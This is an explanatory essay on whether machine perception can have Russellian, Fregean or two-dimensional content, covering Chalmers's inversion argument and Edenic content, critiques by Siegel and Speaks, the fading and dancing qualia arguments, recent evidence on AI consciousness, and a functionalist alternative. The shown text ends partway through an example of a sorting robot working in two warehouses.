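# Whether artificial systems can have perceptual content with Fregean and Russellian structure

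## Russellian, Fregean and two-dimensional content

Perceptual content is what a perceptual state represents about the world, for instance that a book is red or that a cup stands to the left of it. Philosophers who believe in such content disagree about what it consists of. Russellians, who follow Bertrand Russell, think it consists of objects and properties themselves, while Fregeans, who follow Gottlob Frege, think it consists of modes of presentation, which are ways of picking out objects and properties. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that perception has both kinds of content and models them with two functions on possible worlds, an approach called two-dimensional semantics. These views grew out of work on language and human experience. Computer vision systems now have internal states that respond to books and cups, though the systems may have no experience at all. This raises the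 questions of whether those states also have content, which kind they have, and how anyone could tell.

### Content as an accuracy condition

Suppose a woman looks at a red book on her desk. Her experience is accurate if there is a red book there, and inaccurate if, say, the book is white and a red lamp is shining on it. The content of a state is the condition under which the state is accurate. David Chalmers, in *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, calls this a condition of satisfaction. The vehicle of the content is the physical or computational state that has it, such as a pattern of firing in the visual cortex or a list of numbers in a computer's memory. Very different vehicles can have the same content.

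A thing can mislead people without having an accuracy condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* gives the example of a car in a driveway, which may lead someone to conclude wrongly that the neighbour is at home, though nobody would call the car inaccurate. People do have fairly firm intuitions that some experiences are inaccurate, such as when a red fish looks blue, and they have some idea of how the world would have to be for those experiences to be accurate.

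Some philosophers resist this step. Charles Travis holds that seeing only presents a perceiver with her surroundings, and that the question of accuracy arises only when she takes them to be a certain way. On his account, the woman's experience of the book, like the book itself, is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Others regard experience as raw sensation and hold that only the judgements accompanying it can be true or false. However, the view that experiences have accuracy conditions dominates recent work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

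Most of that work is about conscious experience. Chalmers counts a state as a perceptual experience only if it has phenomenal character, which is what it is like to have the experience. Phenomenal content is the content that all experiences with the same phenomenal character share. Content in general does not require phenomenal character, and Chalmers (2004), in *The Representational Character of Experience*, finds it plausible that most or all contents can also occur unconsciously. The early stages of human visual processing, which perceivers are not aware of, would also have content if they have accuracy conditions. This broader notion lets one ask whether machines have content without first settling whether they are conscious.

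### Two Russellian contents

On one account, the experience of the red book is accurate if and only if that particular book, B, is red at a certain location L. This is a structured content whose constituents are B, the property of being red and the location. On another account, the experience is accurate if and only if something at L is red. Here an existential quantifier ("there is") takes the place of B. Both contents are Russellian, because they consist of objects or properties themselves rather than ways of picking them out.

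If someone replaces B with another copy of the same edition while the woman blinks, her next experience may be just like the last but concern a different object, so its book-involving content changes while its existential content stays the same. If she is hallucinating, there is no book to serve as a constituent of the book-involving content. The existential content is still available, and is false unless something red happens to be at L. For reasons like these, most philosophers who give experience a Russellian content choose the existential kind.

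Chalmers takes "here" to mean a location relative to the perceiver, at a certain distance in front of her and at a certain angle. It cannot stand for a fixed point in space, because the woman could have an experience of exactly the same character in another town.

It is also an open question which property redness is. Candidates include a physical property of surfaces, such as the profile of light they reflect, a disposition to cause certain experiences, a mental property that perceivers project onto things, and a primitive quality that does not appear in physics. Chalmers sets out the Fregean view using a physical property, which he calls physical redness, and the later example of the four worlds depends on that choice.

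### Fregean content

"Hesperus" was an ancient name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and astronomers discovered that both are Venus. The extension of a representation is the object or property that it picks out, so the two names have the same extension. Each name contributes Venus to the Russellian content of a sentence, so "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" both attribute planethood to Venus. Yet a rational person who does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus may accept one sentence and doubt the other. Because the names play different roles in her reasoning, a Fregean concludes that they differ in an aspect of meaning other than extension.

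Frege was not very clear about what a mode of presentation is. Chalmers treats it as a condition on extension, which is a condition that something must meet to be what the representation picks out. For "Hesperus", the condition is roughly being the bright object visible at a certain point in the evening sky, and for "Phosphorus", it is roughly being the bright object visible at a certain point in the morning sky. Venus meets both. If it had turned out that one star shone in the evening and another in the morning, the names would have picked out different things. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" therefore has the trivial Russellian content that Venus is identical with itself and a nontrivial Fregean content, roughly that the bright evening object is the bright morning object. Chalmers is a pluralist who accepts both kinds of content because they explain different things.

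Chalmers then applies the apparatus to perception. Phenomenal redness is a property of experiences, the character that seeing red things typically has for people like us, whereas redness is a property of things like books. The experience of the red book attributes a colour to the book under a mode of presentation that Chalmers describes, as a first approximation, as the property that normally causes phenomenally red experiences in me. The book's own mode of presentation is roughly the object that is causing this experience. Together, these give the experience its Fregean content, which is that the object causing this experience has the property that normally causes phenomenally red experiences in me.

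The colour condition picks out physical redness in the woman's actual surroundings. In a community with different eyes or surroundings, physically green things might normally cause experiences of the same character, and the same condition would pick out physical greenness there.

The words "in me" matter because replacing them with "in my community" would make most experiences illusory for a person whose colour experiences are inverted relative to everyone else's, which Chalmers considers an odd result. He leaves open whether the content should refer to "the object causing this experience" or include only the existential claim that "there is an object at such a place". Suppose that the woman hallucinates a red book and, by coincidence, a red book is lying exactly where she seems to see one. If her experience counts as inaccurate, the causal clause belongs in its content, but if it counts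 as accurate, the purely existential version is better.

Russellian and Fregean content also differ in how far they depend on the environment. A content is narrow if two internally identical systems must share it whatever their environments, and wide if they need not. The standard illustration is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its oceans has a different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. Two internally matching thinkers, one on each planet, would both use the word "water" to express their thoughts, but one thinks about H2O and the other about XYZ. What they think about is wide, but they can share a condition such as "the clear liquid in the oceans around me". The attribution of physical redness is wide in the same way. Chalmers argues that the Fregean content of the colour experience is narrow, and this is part of his case that phenomenal content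 is Fregean.

### Centered worlds and the two intensions

Possible worlds make these notions more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* defines an intension as a function that gives an expression's extension at every possible world. The extension of a whole sentence is by convention its truth value. Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that intensions behave much like Frege's modes of presentation. This works for some pairs of terms, such as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Even if all actual creatures with one have the other, some possible worlds contain creatures with hearts but no kidneys, so the two terms have different intensions. The suggestion fails for names if Saul Kripke is right that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both pick out Venus in every possible world, because the two names then have the same intension despite differing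 in mode of presentation.

Two-dimensional semantics recovers the difference by considering each world in two ways. For example, we can consider a world whose oceans contain XYZ as actual or as counterfactual. If we consider it as actual, we suppose that our own oceans turn out to contain XYZ, and on that supposition water is XYZ. If we consider it as counterfactual, we accept that our oceans contain H2O and ask what would have been the case had they contained XYZ. Water would still have been H2O, and the oceans would have contained something else. In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Chalmers assigns every expression an intension for each way of considering worlds.

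The primary intension is a function from centered worlds, each considered as actual, to extensions or truth values. A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked as the point of view. The center is necessary because what some representations pick out depends on who has them. The primary intension of "I" picks out the individual at the center, such as Napoleon in a world centered on him. The secondary intension is a function from uncentered worlds, considered as counterfactual, to extensions or truth values. When Chalmers uses "I", its secondary intension picks out Chalmers in every world. Other two-dimensional theories, such as Robert Stalnaker's, which uses the diagonal proposition, interpret the two dimensions differently.

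For perception, the primary intension models Fregean content. At a centered world, the primary intension of the colour element in the woman's experience picks out whatever property normally causes phenomenally red experiences in the individual at the centre. The primary intension of the whole experience is true there if the object that the individual is looking at has that property, and false otherwise. The secondary intension models Russellian content, and is true at a world if and only if B is physically red there.

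Chalmers illustrates the primary intension with four centered worlds and two physical properties, P1 and P2. In W1 the seen object has P1, and P1 normally causes phenomenally red experiences in the perceiver. In W2 the object has P2, and P2 normally causes phenomenally red experiences. In W3 the object has P1, but P1 normally causes phenomenally green experiences. In W4 the object has P2, and P2 normally causes phenomenally green experiences. The last column of the table extends his example by giving the secondary intension, assuming that W1 is the actual world, that the object is B in all four worlds, and that nothing has both P1 and P2.

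| World | Property of the seen object | Experiences it normally causes | Primary intension | Secondary intension, if W1 is actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | P1 | phenomenally red | true | true |
| W2 | P2 | phenomenally red | true | false |
| W3 | P1 | phenomenally green | false | true |
| W4 | P2 | phenomenally green | false | false |

Someone having a phenomenally red experience cannot tell by looking whether W1 or W2 is actual, but her experience is accurate either way. If W3 or W4 is actual, the book has a property that normally looks green to her, so something is wrong with the present viewing conditions and her experience is inaccurate. The secondary intension sorts the same worlds differently. If W1 is actual, the experience attributes P1 to the book, and it is accurate at any other world if and only if the book has P1 there.

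One can test the secondary intension with counterfactual questions. If the woman had closed her eyes and the book had stayed where it was, things would intuitively still have been as she actually perceives them to be. One can ask the same question about a case where the book is just as it is, but she is built so that it normally looks green to her. Chalmers thinks the intuition here is less clear, though he finds some pull towards yes. If the answer is yes, the secondary intension is true at W3.

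The primary intension of an experience is harder to define exactly, so Chalmers characterises it through beliefs that endorse the experience. A belief endorses an experience when it takes the experience, or some aspect of it, at face value. The primary intension of an experience is true at W if and only if the primary intension of every possible belief that endorses the experience is true at W. A belief's primary intension is easier to define. It is true at W if ideal reasoning leads from the hypothesis that W is actual to the belief. Chalmers does not define an experience's primary intension as true at W if the experience is accurate on the supposition that W is actual, because one may want to evaluate the experience at worlds where it does not occur, since its content is mostly about books and not about itself. It is not obvious that any belief could endorse the experiences of an animal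 without concepts, so Chalmers calls the formula a useful characterisation rather than a definition. The same doubt applies to a machine that has no beliefs.

### Structure, manner and concepts

Chalmers says that contents are associated with intensions but avoids identifying the two, because contents may have a finer structure. The proposition composed of the book B, redness and a location determines a function from worlds to truth values, but the function has no parts corresponding to the book and its colour. Fregean content may be structured in the same way, with one condition each for the object, the colour and the place. Some experiences also seem to differ in content but not in intension. In Christopher Peacocke's example, one sees a figure first as a square and then as a regular diamond, though no possible world contains one without the other. M. C. Escher's endless staircase and the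 waterfall illusion, in which a stationary thing seems to move and stay still at once, also look very different. The set of worlds in which things are as they appear is empty in both cases, so a theory that identifies content with a set of worlds gives both the same content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

A mode of presentation is different from a manner of representation. A manner is a psychological or functional feature of the representing state. For example, one may see that a book is red or believe it with one's eyes shut, and one may represent something in a way that allows one to report it or in a way that does not. Chalmers insists that a mode of presentation is an abstract condition, not a psychological feature. It is part of the content, and things in the world can meet it or fail to meet it. Being visual is not such a condition, because it characterizes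 the state, not what the state represents. So finding that two states of a system differ in format, location or use shows at most that they differ in manner or vehicle, and leaves open whether they also differ in mode of presentation.

Chalmers holds that a perceiver need not possess any of the concepts in the theorist's description of Fregean content. This is his reply to the objection that the Fregean account credits perceivers with too much thought, since few people looking at a book have normal causes in mind, and infants and animals presumably never do. An experience can attribute a shade to a book even if the subject has no concept of that shade, and can do so under the condition described above even if she has no concept of experience or causation. The condition is fundamentally a mapping from possibilities to extensions, which the English phrase describes only roughly. Frege's own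 modes of presentation required concepts, but Chalmers keeps their structure without that requirement. Philosophers call content of this kind nonconceptual, and Gauker notes in *Chalmers' conception of nonconceptual content of perception* that José Bermúdez, Peacocke and Michael Tye also use the word to mean that the perceiver may lack the concepts that correspond to the content. Russellian content is no more demanding, since the woman's experience can have redness as a constituent of its content without her having a concept of redness. A machine's lack of concepts would therefore not by itself rule out either kind of content.

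### Three kinds of machine

A vision encoder is a neural network that receives an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Engineers train such networks to name what is in a picture, match pictures with captions, or fill in missing parts. An internal state of the encoder is the pattern of activations at some layer while it processes an image. A vision-language model joins an encoder to a language model and can answer written questions about a picture. Its internal states may depend on the picture, the wording of the question and the part of the answer it has already produced. A camera-guided robot runs a policy, a network that turns camera frames, often together with readings of the robot's joints, into motor commands. The policy learns from demonstrations or from rewards.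 Its internal state is the pattern of activations at a given moment, which affects whether the robot's gripper closes on a book or misses it.

In all three, the input is proximal. Proximal features, such as pixel values or the light falling on a retina, belong to the stimulus at the sensor, while distal features, such as the colour of the book, belong to things in the world. If the red book is half in shadow, the pixel values differ sharply between the two halves of the cover, but the distal colour is uniform. A system has perceptual constancy when it represents the distal feature as the same while the proximal stimulus varies. Some philosophers propose that an experience in such a case represents one colour across the whole cover, under modes of presentation that vary with the light and shade.

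Binding is the representation of which property belongs to which object, as when a system distinguishes a red book beside a blue cup from a blue book beside a red cup. In a Frege case, a system represents one thing in two ways but fails to treat the two representations as being of the same thing. An astronomer who doubts that Hesperus is Phosphorus is in a Frege case. A robot might also be in one if it sees a book both directly and in a mirror, and plans to fetch two books.

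### Four questions about a machine state

To have content at all, the state must have a condition under which it is accurate, so it must be possible for the state to be in error. A reliable correlation between activations and red books is not obviously enough, since a car in the driveway may correlate well with the neighbour being at home without representing that fact.

Content is perceptual only if it concerns what the system is sensing. A vision-language model may represent a red book because the user typed "red book", without receiving an image, and that content would not be perceptual. Some philosophers would add that perceptual content must belong to a conscious experience. If they are right, whether an artificial system can have perceptual content depends partly on whether it can be conscious.

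Content has Russellian structure if it assigns a property to an object, or at least to something at a place. Suppose an encoder goes into exactly the same state for a red book beside a blue cup as for a blue book beside a red cup. That state may still represent that red, blue, a book and a cup are all present, but it cannot have the content that the book is red.

To determine whether an artificial system's state has Fregean structure, one looks for conditions that fix what the state's elements pick out, and for cases in which two such conditions pick out the same thing. Almost any network will produce two different activation patterns for two photographs of one book taken from different sides. This difference alone shows only that there are two vehicles. The patterns involve two modes of presentation if each has its own condition on what it picks out, so that the two could have picked out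 different books if the world had been arranged differently.

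## The view that perceptual Fregean content requires consciousness

Chalmers's condition for the colour of the red book refers to experience. If every perceptual mode of presentation is of this kind, a machine without experiences has no perceptual Fregean content, however well its camera and network perform. Chalmers reaches this condition by arguing that experiences with the same phenomenal character need not share any ordinary Russellian content.

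### The inversion argument

Chalmers starts from four premises:

1. Some phenomenally red experiences of ordinary objects are accurate.
2. Necessarily, a phenomenally red experience of an object is accurate if and only if the object has the property that the experience attributes to it.
3. Colour experiences attribute nonrelational properties, which an object can have whatever its relations to perceivers or to anything else.
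4. For any accurate phenomenally red experience of an ordinary object, there could be an inaccurate phenomenally red experience of an object with the same nonrelational properties.

He concludes that there is no property that every possible phenomenally red experience attributes.

The fourth premise needs an example. Suppose Ann looks at a ripe apple in daylight and has an accurate phenomenally red experience. People in another community have somewhat different eyes, so apples of this sort normally cause phenomenally green experiences in them, and quite different objects cause phenomenally red ones. In odd lighting, such an apple causes a phenomenally red experience in Bea, a member of this community. Intuitively, Bea misperceives the apple's colour. By the second premise, Ann's apple has the property that her experience attributes to it, and Bea's apple lacks the property that hers attributes.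 But the apples have the same nonrelational properties, and colour experiences attribute only nonrelational properties, so the two experiences must attribute different properties.

Ann and Bea might even look at the same apple. Then Chalmers doesn't need the premise about nonrelational properties, because no apple can both have and lack a property at the same time. One remaining reply, close to a view of the philosopher Andy Egan, is that both experiences might attribute something incomplete, "normally causes phenomenally red experiences in ...", and each perceiver fills the gap. Chalmers answers that a phrase with a gap in it does not stand for a property.

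Russellians deny different premises depending on what they take redness to be. Physicalists such as Michael Tye and Fred Dretske think that all phenomenally red experiences attribute the same physical property, physical redness. On their view, no such experience of a physically red apple gets its colour wrong, so the inversion in the fourth premise is impossible. Chalmers objects that what an experience is like would then depend on things that may be far away and in the distant past. He also considers a person whose surroundings change so that one of her states gradually shifts from representing red to representing green. For a while it would be indeterminate which colour the state represents, and he finds it hard to say what her experience could be like during that time (striped, perhaps, or with one colour superimposed on the other).

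Sydney Shoemaker holds that the attributed properties are relational. On his dispositionalist view, experience attributes dispositions to cause certain experiences, but the view must specify who would have them. If the disposition concerns one particular perceiver, then two perceivers' experiences attribute different properties even when they have the same phenomenal character. Shoemaker appeals to a disposition to cause the experience in at least one sort of creature in some circumstances, but every object has that disposition, so no colour experience could be illusory.

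Projectivists, such as Paul Boghossian and David Velleman, hold that experience attributes to apples a property that really belongs to experiences or to the visual field. Many primitivists, such as Barry Maund, hold that it attributes a simple quality that no physical object has. Both groups deny that phenomenally red experiences of ordinary objects are ever accurate. Other primitivists, including John Campbell, think that apples do have such qualities, so they have to resist the inversion instead. Chalmers asks them about an apple that normally looks red to one community and green to another. If both communities see it accurately, similar reasoning implies that the apple has every colour. If only one does, we have little reason to think it is ours.

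The argument is valid, so its strength depends on how firmly one holds the premises. Chalmers claims only that each premise has strong intuitive support and that together they make a prima facie case. A physicalist who accepts that phenomenal character depends on the environment can reject the conclusion without contradiction.

### A condition that mentions experience

Chalmers accepts all four premises, so he needs another kind of content for Ann and Bea to share. That content is the Fregean condition "the property that normally causes phenomenally red experiences in me". Ann's experience is then accurate and Bea's is inaccurate, which is the intuitive result, because Ann's apple has the property that normally causes such experiences in her, and Bea's apple lacks the property that normally causes them in Bea.

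Chalmers also uses Shoemaker's disposition to cause red experiences, but only to settle which property an experience attributes. That property is physical, and the apple could have had it in a world without perceivers. Speaks, in his review *David Chalmers, The Character of Consciousness*, adds that Chalmers can deny that colour experiences represent dispositions because their content includes only the primary intension, not the phrase about normal causes that describes that intension.

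Chalmers then identifies phenomenal redness with a way of representing something. The content alone is not enough, because an unconscious state or a belief might attribute a property under the same condition, so he also specifies the manner of representation. An experience is phenomenally red if and only if it represents, in a perceptual and phenomenal manner, something as having the property that normally causes phenomenally red experiences in me. Phenomenal character appears in both the manner and the content, so Chalmers calls the theory doubly nonreductive.

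Reductive representationalists, including Dretske and Tye, try to explain both content and the manner of representation without phenomenal terms. Speaks observes that Chalmers's view of content makes this harder, because even a purely physical account of the manner would leave a phenomenal term in the content. One could also replace "phenomenally red experiences" in Chalmers's condition with a functional term and keep the rest, so that machines without experiences could have content of this form.

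### Three objections and Eden

Several objections to the Fregean theory come from reflection on what seeing is like. Chalmers describes Jack and Jill, who live in different surroundings but have experiences with the same phenomenal character. Things with property X normally cause Jack's phenomenally green experiences, and things with property Y normally cause Jill's. In a strong sense, the things look the same to both, as though a single property appeared to them. On the Fregean theory, however, their experiences share a condition but represent different properties. Chalmers calls this the objection from relationality, because the phenomenal character of an experience seems by itself to relate the perceiver to a particular property. Shoemaker makes the same point with a light brown object in shadow and a dark brown object in full light, which can look alike without any illusion. He says the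 likeness seems to be in the objects, and he finds it implausible that it lies only in how perception represents them.

The objection from simplicity is that seeing a red book seems to involve only the book and its colour, not normal causes or experiences. Chalmers's point that perceivers need not have the concepts in his formula answers part of this objection. He also replies that phenomenal character only has to fix phenomenal content, and that the content need not copy the character's structure. But he grants that this leaves unexplained how such a simple experience comes to have such a complicated content.

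The objection from internal unity concerns cases where experiences differ in character but seem to present the same property. A table looks flat and feels flat, and the flatness seems to be one property. If the visual condition picks out whatever normally causes certain visual experiences, and the tactile condition picks out whatever normally causes certain tactile ones, they pick out the same property only by luck. The Fregean could put both experiences under one type that spans the senses and define the condition in terms of that type. But each experience belongs to many types, and Chalmers admits that choosing this one looks ad hoc.

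Chalmers takes these objections to show that the Fregean theory is incomplete rather than false, and he completes it with an account of what he calls Edenic content. Eden is an imaginary world in which things are exactly as perception presents them. Apples there have perfect redness, a simple quality spread over their surfaces, whose nature perceivers grasp just by looking. The Edenic content of a phenomenally red experience is that something has this quality. This content is Russellian because perfect redness itself is a constituent. It is also phenomenal, because every experience with the same phenomenal character attributes the same perfect quality, whatever the environment.

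Chalmers thinks that nothing in our world is perfectly red. Illusions show that one can have a phenomenally red experience without perfect redness. Science can explain colour vision in terms of light, surfaces and brains, without perfect redness. The strongest reason is that the same apple could look red to one community and green to another. It cannot plausibly be both perfectly red and perfectly green, and nothing favours one community over the other. It follows that our colour experiences are never perfectly accurate. Yet people still distinguish seeing a red wall from seeing a white wall in red light, and they call the first experience accurate.

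To keep this distinction, Chalmers proposes a two-stage theory with two standards of accuracy. A phenomenally red experience is perfectly accurate if its object has perfect redness. It is accurate by the ordinary standard if its object has a property that matches perfect redness, roughly, a property that plays the role in our world that perfect redness plays in Eden. The main part of that role is normally causing phenomenally red experiences, so the ordinary standard yields the Fregean condition. On this theory, the Edenic content of an experience determines its Fregean content, which together with the environment determines an ordinary Russellian content, such as the attribution of physical redness.

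Chalmers can answer each objection at the Edenic stage. Perfect greenness is the property that appears to both Jack and Jill. Edenic content is as simple as the experience seems to be, and does not involve causes. Sight and touch both attribute perfect flatness, so their agreement is no coincidence. Chalmers thus brings a Russellian element back into phenomenal content, but that element consists of properties that nothing has.

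### Siegel's cyclist and Speaks's changing wall

Siegel (2013), in *Are There Edenic Grounds of Perceptual Intentionality?*, criticises both the account of perfect properties and its consequences for belief. Our acquaintance with perfect properties should rule out Frege cases in Eden. If a perceiver encounters the same perfect property twice, ideal reflection should be enough for her to know that it is the same.

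Siegel describes a cyclist who feels the slope of a road partly through the resistance of the pedals. No single degree of resistance is the correct feel of flatness, because the resistance she feels also depends on how tired she is. Suppose she feels a certain resistance and rationally judges that the road is flat. A little later her legs are tired and the resistance feels slightly greater. She is a novice and cannot tell how much of the increase comes from her legs, so she rationally suspends judgement about whether the road is still flat. Siegel argues that the later experience may nevertheless present the road as flat. If so, the cyclist has felt perfect flatness twice, but cannot tell from her experience, or by reflecting on it, that she felt the same property both times.

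One could reply that the later experience must present a slight slope, or a range of slopes, because anyone who has the concept of flatness would apply it to an experience of perfect flatness. Siegel answers that learning to apply a concept in more situations need not change the experiences themselves. Similar cases can involve two senses. The tired cyclist might see that the road is flat but be unsure of the slope she feels in the pedals. Someone who hears six taps in three pairs and then sees six flashes in a row might not know whether the numbers were the same. If these are real Frege cases, the Edenic stage does not provide the unity between sight and touch that Chalmers introduced it to explain. And if two phenomenally different experiences can present the same flatness, modes of presentation are needed even in Eden.

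In her other criticism, Siegel imagines a person who looks at a pomegranate and learns that her experience is accurate by ordinary standards. One would expect her to believe, reasonably, that the fruit has the very quality it seems to have. On Chalmers's theory, the fruit seems perfectly red, but she may conclude only that it has some property matching perfect redness. So in ordinary life people would have to disregard how things most immediately look and believe something else. Siegel finds this psychologically implausible, because people find it hard to disbelieve their senses even when they have good reason to. Some patients with schizophrenia report that the voices become easier to ignore once medication makes them quieter. She concludes that Edenic content would play hardly any part in forming or justifying perceptual beliefs.

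Speaks (2009), in *Fregeanism about perceptual content*, raises a difficulty for the condition itself. Suppose the same surfaces normally cause both phenomenally red and phenomenally green experiences in someone, and her experience flips between the two as she looks at a wall. Both conditions pick out the same property of the wall, so her experience represents the wall as having a constant colour, which Speaks considers absurd. One could require each condition to pick out the same property in all circumstances, but then the theory would lose the differences in content it was supposed to supply. The two-stage theory offers a partial answer, since the wall seems to change between perfect red and perfect green. But her experience still represents the wall as constant in colour at the ordinary Russellian level. Elsewhere Speaks argues for a Russellian treatment of both belief and experience,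 claiming that differences in Fregean sense do not explain why some identity statements are more informative than others.

### Consciousness as the source of content

Chalmers's theory belongs to a family of views on which consciousness grounds intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things. John Searle's is the most demanding. He thinks that all genuine content depends on consciousness, and that a subject can represent something only if she at some time has, or at least could have, a corresponding conscious state. Terence Horgan and John Tienson claim only that mental states have an important kind of content because of their phenomenal character.

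Horgan and Tienson argue from phenomenal duplicates, subjects whose experiences have exactly the same character. They consider a brain in a vat whose experiences are just like those of someone walking through a town. On their view, the brain represents its surroundings in many respects as the walker represents hers, although it is actually in a vat. If so, a good deal of an experience's content depends on its phenomenal character and very little on the objects that normally cause it. Charles Siewert reaches a similar conclusion from single experiences. If an X-shaped thing seems to someone to be in front of her, she is right or wrong depending on what is there, and any experience of the same character would be right or wrong in the same way.

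Not everyone accepts the inference. *Phenomenal Intentionality Rejected* defends the claim that if phenomenal character alone fixed the contents of visual experiences, those contents would have to be Fregean. Its conclusion casts doubt on the method behind the brain-in-a-vat argument. That argument calls for caution partly because it relies on intuitions about what such a brain would represent, and philosophers who think content depends on causal contact with the world will not share those intuitions.

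Chalmers sympathises with this family of views, although he allows unconscious representation. He also doubts that we can explain content by starting from phenomenal character, because we cannot adequately describe an experience's character without saying how it presents the world. He concludes that neither consciousness nor intentionality is more fundamental.

A robot with no experiences might still reliably fetch red books. In a world centered on that robot, the condition "the property that normally causes phenomenally red experiences in me" picks out nothing, because the robot has no such experiences. A state with that condition as its content would be inaccurate even when the robot was looking at a red book in good light, so the condition cannot distinguish the robot's correct states from its errors. The robot also has no Edenic content, because perceivers become acquainted with perfect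 qualities only through experience.

A person might unconsciously register a book's colour under a condition defined in terms of her colour experiences, because she has such experiences at other times and they have normal causes, whereas the robot never has colour experiences. On Searle's view, the robot would lack any genuine content, including Russellian content. On Chalmers's view, it lacks the particular Fregean content that goes with colour experience but may still represent things in some other way.

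The inversion argument concerns what experiences share because of their phenomenal character. A state without phenomenal character might still pick out a property under some other condition, and the argument does not by itself rule this out. The conclusion that machines without experience have no perceptual modes of presentation requires the further claim that such modes always involve experience. Chalmers mentions experience in the colour condition because this fits our judgements about Ann and Bea, who are both conscious.

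A robot with conscious perceptual experiences, by contrast, would have Fregean content of Chalmers's kind, even if the character of those experiences was unfamiliar to us. If infrared light normally caused experiences of some character Q in the robot, its experience would attribute whatever property met the condition "the property that normally causes Q experiences in me", and that property might have no name in any human language. A system that was conscious only while processing text would lack this content because it would have no colour experiences. Behaviour alone would not show whether a robot had such content, since two robots might sort books equally well even if only one was conscious.

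### Why a functional duplicate would have the same content

Chalmers also argues that some artificial systems would be conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends a principle of organizational invariance. It says that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same character. Functional organization here is the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, its inputs and its outputs. The grain must be fine enough to fix all the system's behavioural capacities, and the two systems must go through corresponding states at corresponding times.

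The fading qualia argument is meant to show that such a duplicate has at least some experiences ("qualia" means the phenomenal qualities of experience). In the thought experiment, a woman's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips that do exactly what the neurons did, until her whole brain is silicon. If the final system has no experiences, then either her experience vanishes completely when some single neuron is replaced, which would be an oddly abrupt break, or it fades gradually. If it fades, then at some stage she looks at something bright red but has only a pale pink experience. Because her organization is unchanged, she still says and judges that she sees bright red. She would be rational and attentive but thoroughly wrong about her own experience, which Chalmers finds very implausible.

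The dancing qualia argument is directed against duplicates whose experiences differ in character. Suppose that a silicon copy of part of the woman's visual system would produce blue experiences where her neurons produce red ones. A surgeon installs the copy beside the neurons, with a switch that puts one or the other in control. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make her experience of an apple dance between red and blue. Since both circuits affect the rest of her brain in the same way, she would not notice or report any change, even while paying close attention. Chalmers thinks this too is very implausible.

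Both arguments assume that a rational person could not be so mistaken about her own experience. An opponent can reply that a system whose organization has not changed should be expected to judge that nothing has changed. Chalmers's principle is about the laws of nature in our world, so he does not claim that such mistakes are inconceivable, and he allows that functional duplicates without experience exist in worlds with other laws. He therefore calls his position nonreductive functionalism, on which functional organization determines experience but is not the same thing as experience.

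If the principle is true, a silicon duplicate of Ann that looks at her apple has a phenomenally red experience, and so has the same Fregean content as Ann. But such a duplicate may be physically impossible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if every physically possible conscious system is made of neurons, glia and the like, because the laws of nature may not let other materials realize the required organization.

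Even if silicon can realize the relevant organization, the principle applies only to a duplicate of something that is already conscious. A vision encoder may name colours as people do, and a vision-language model may answer questions about a picture as well as a person, but their activations do not correspond state by state to anything in a human brain. The principle gives no reason to think that such systems are conscious or that they are not, since it does not specify how different from ours an organization can be and still produce experience.

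### Evidence about consciousness in AI systems

Recent evidence comes mainly from searching inside language models for features that theories of consciousness link to experience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity stage that broadcasts it to many specialised processes. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported signatures of a global workspace in language models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted activation patterns for known concepts into language models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. The best models detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Experts are divided, and few think the matter is settled. In a 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola, Chalmers and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 25 per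 cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70 per cent chance by 2100.

A workspace is a functional arrangement, so finding one in a model supports the claim that the model is conscious only to the extent that global workspace theory is true and the model's workspace is of the right kind. The theory is disputed. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which tested it against a rival theory on human subjects, reported results that conflicted with some predictions of each. Reports of internal states are no more decisive, because a system could detect and report its own activations without consciously experiencing anything in doing so. None of these findings makes a language model a functional duplicate of a person, so the fading and dancing qualia arguments do not apply to it. The findings also do not bear directly on perception, because a workspace that broadcasts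 information about text need not involve visual experience. Without visual experience, the model would have no property that normally causes phenomenally red experiences in it.

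## The view that functional role is enough for Fregean content

Chalmers's colour condition fails for a robot without experiences because it refers to "phenomenally red experiences", and the robot has none. A functionalist can replace that phrase with S, a type of internal state that the robot enters when it processes certain camera images. The condition becomes "the property that normally causes S in this system", which can pick out a property whether or not the system is conscious. On this view, a state has Fregean content if it has the right functional role, that is, the right causal relations to the system's inputs, outputs and other internal states.

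This view is separate from Chalmers's nonreductive functionalism, which is about consciousness. A functionalist about Fregean content need not claim anything about experience, and can apply the view to a machine organized nothing like a brain.

The functionalist has to define S by its effects inside the system and on the system's behaviour. For example, S might be the state that leads a robot to group an object with certain others and put it in the left-hand bin. If S were instead defined as the state that red objects cause, no system could be in S in surroundings where something else normally caused it, and the condition would pick out redness everywhere. When S is defined by its effects, what normally causes it depends on the environment, though someone still has to say which environment counts as normal.

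The replacement avoids several difficulties for Chalmers's theory. It removes the phenomenal term that made his account of content hard to combine with a reductive theory. The objections from relationality, simplicity and internal unity also lose most of their force, because they appeal to what seeing is like, and a robot without experiences has no phenomenal character that its content could fit badly. Speaks's example of the changing wall also loses most of its force. If a robot alternates between S and another state while facing one object, and a single property of surfaces normally causes both, then the robot has two states for one property, which is not absurd.

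### A robot in two warehouses

A sorting robot stands beside a conveyor belt. It has to detect reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength, and each parcel has one of two reflectances, P1 or P2. In warehouse A the lamps are white, and P1 normally causes state S in the robot. In warehouse B the lamps are tinted, so P2 surfaces send the camera the same light that P1 surfaces send it in A, and P2 normally causes S. The robot's network is the same in both warehouses.

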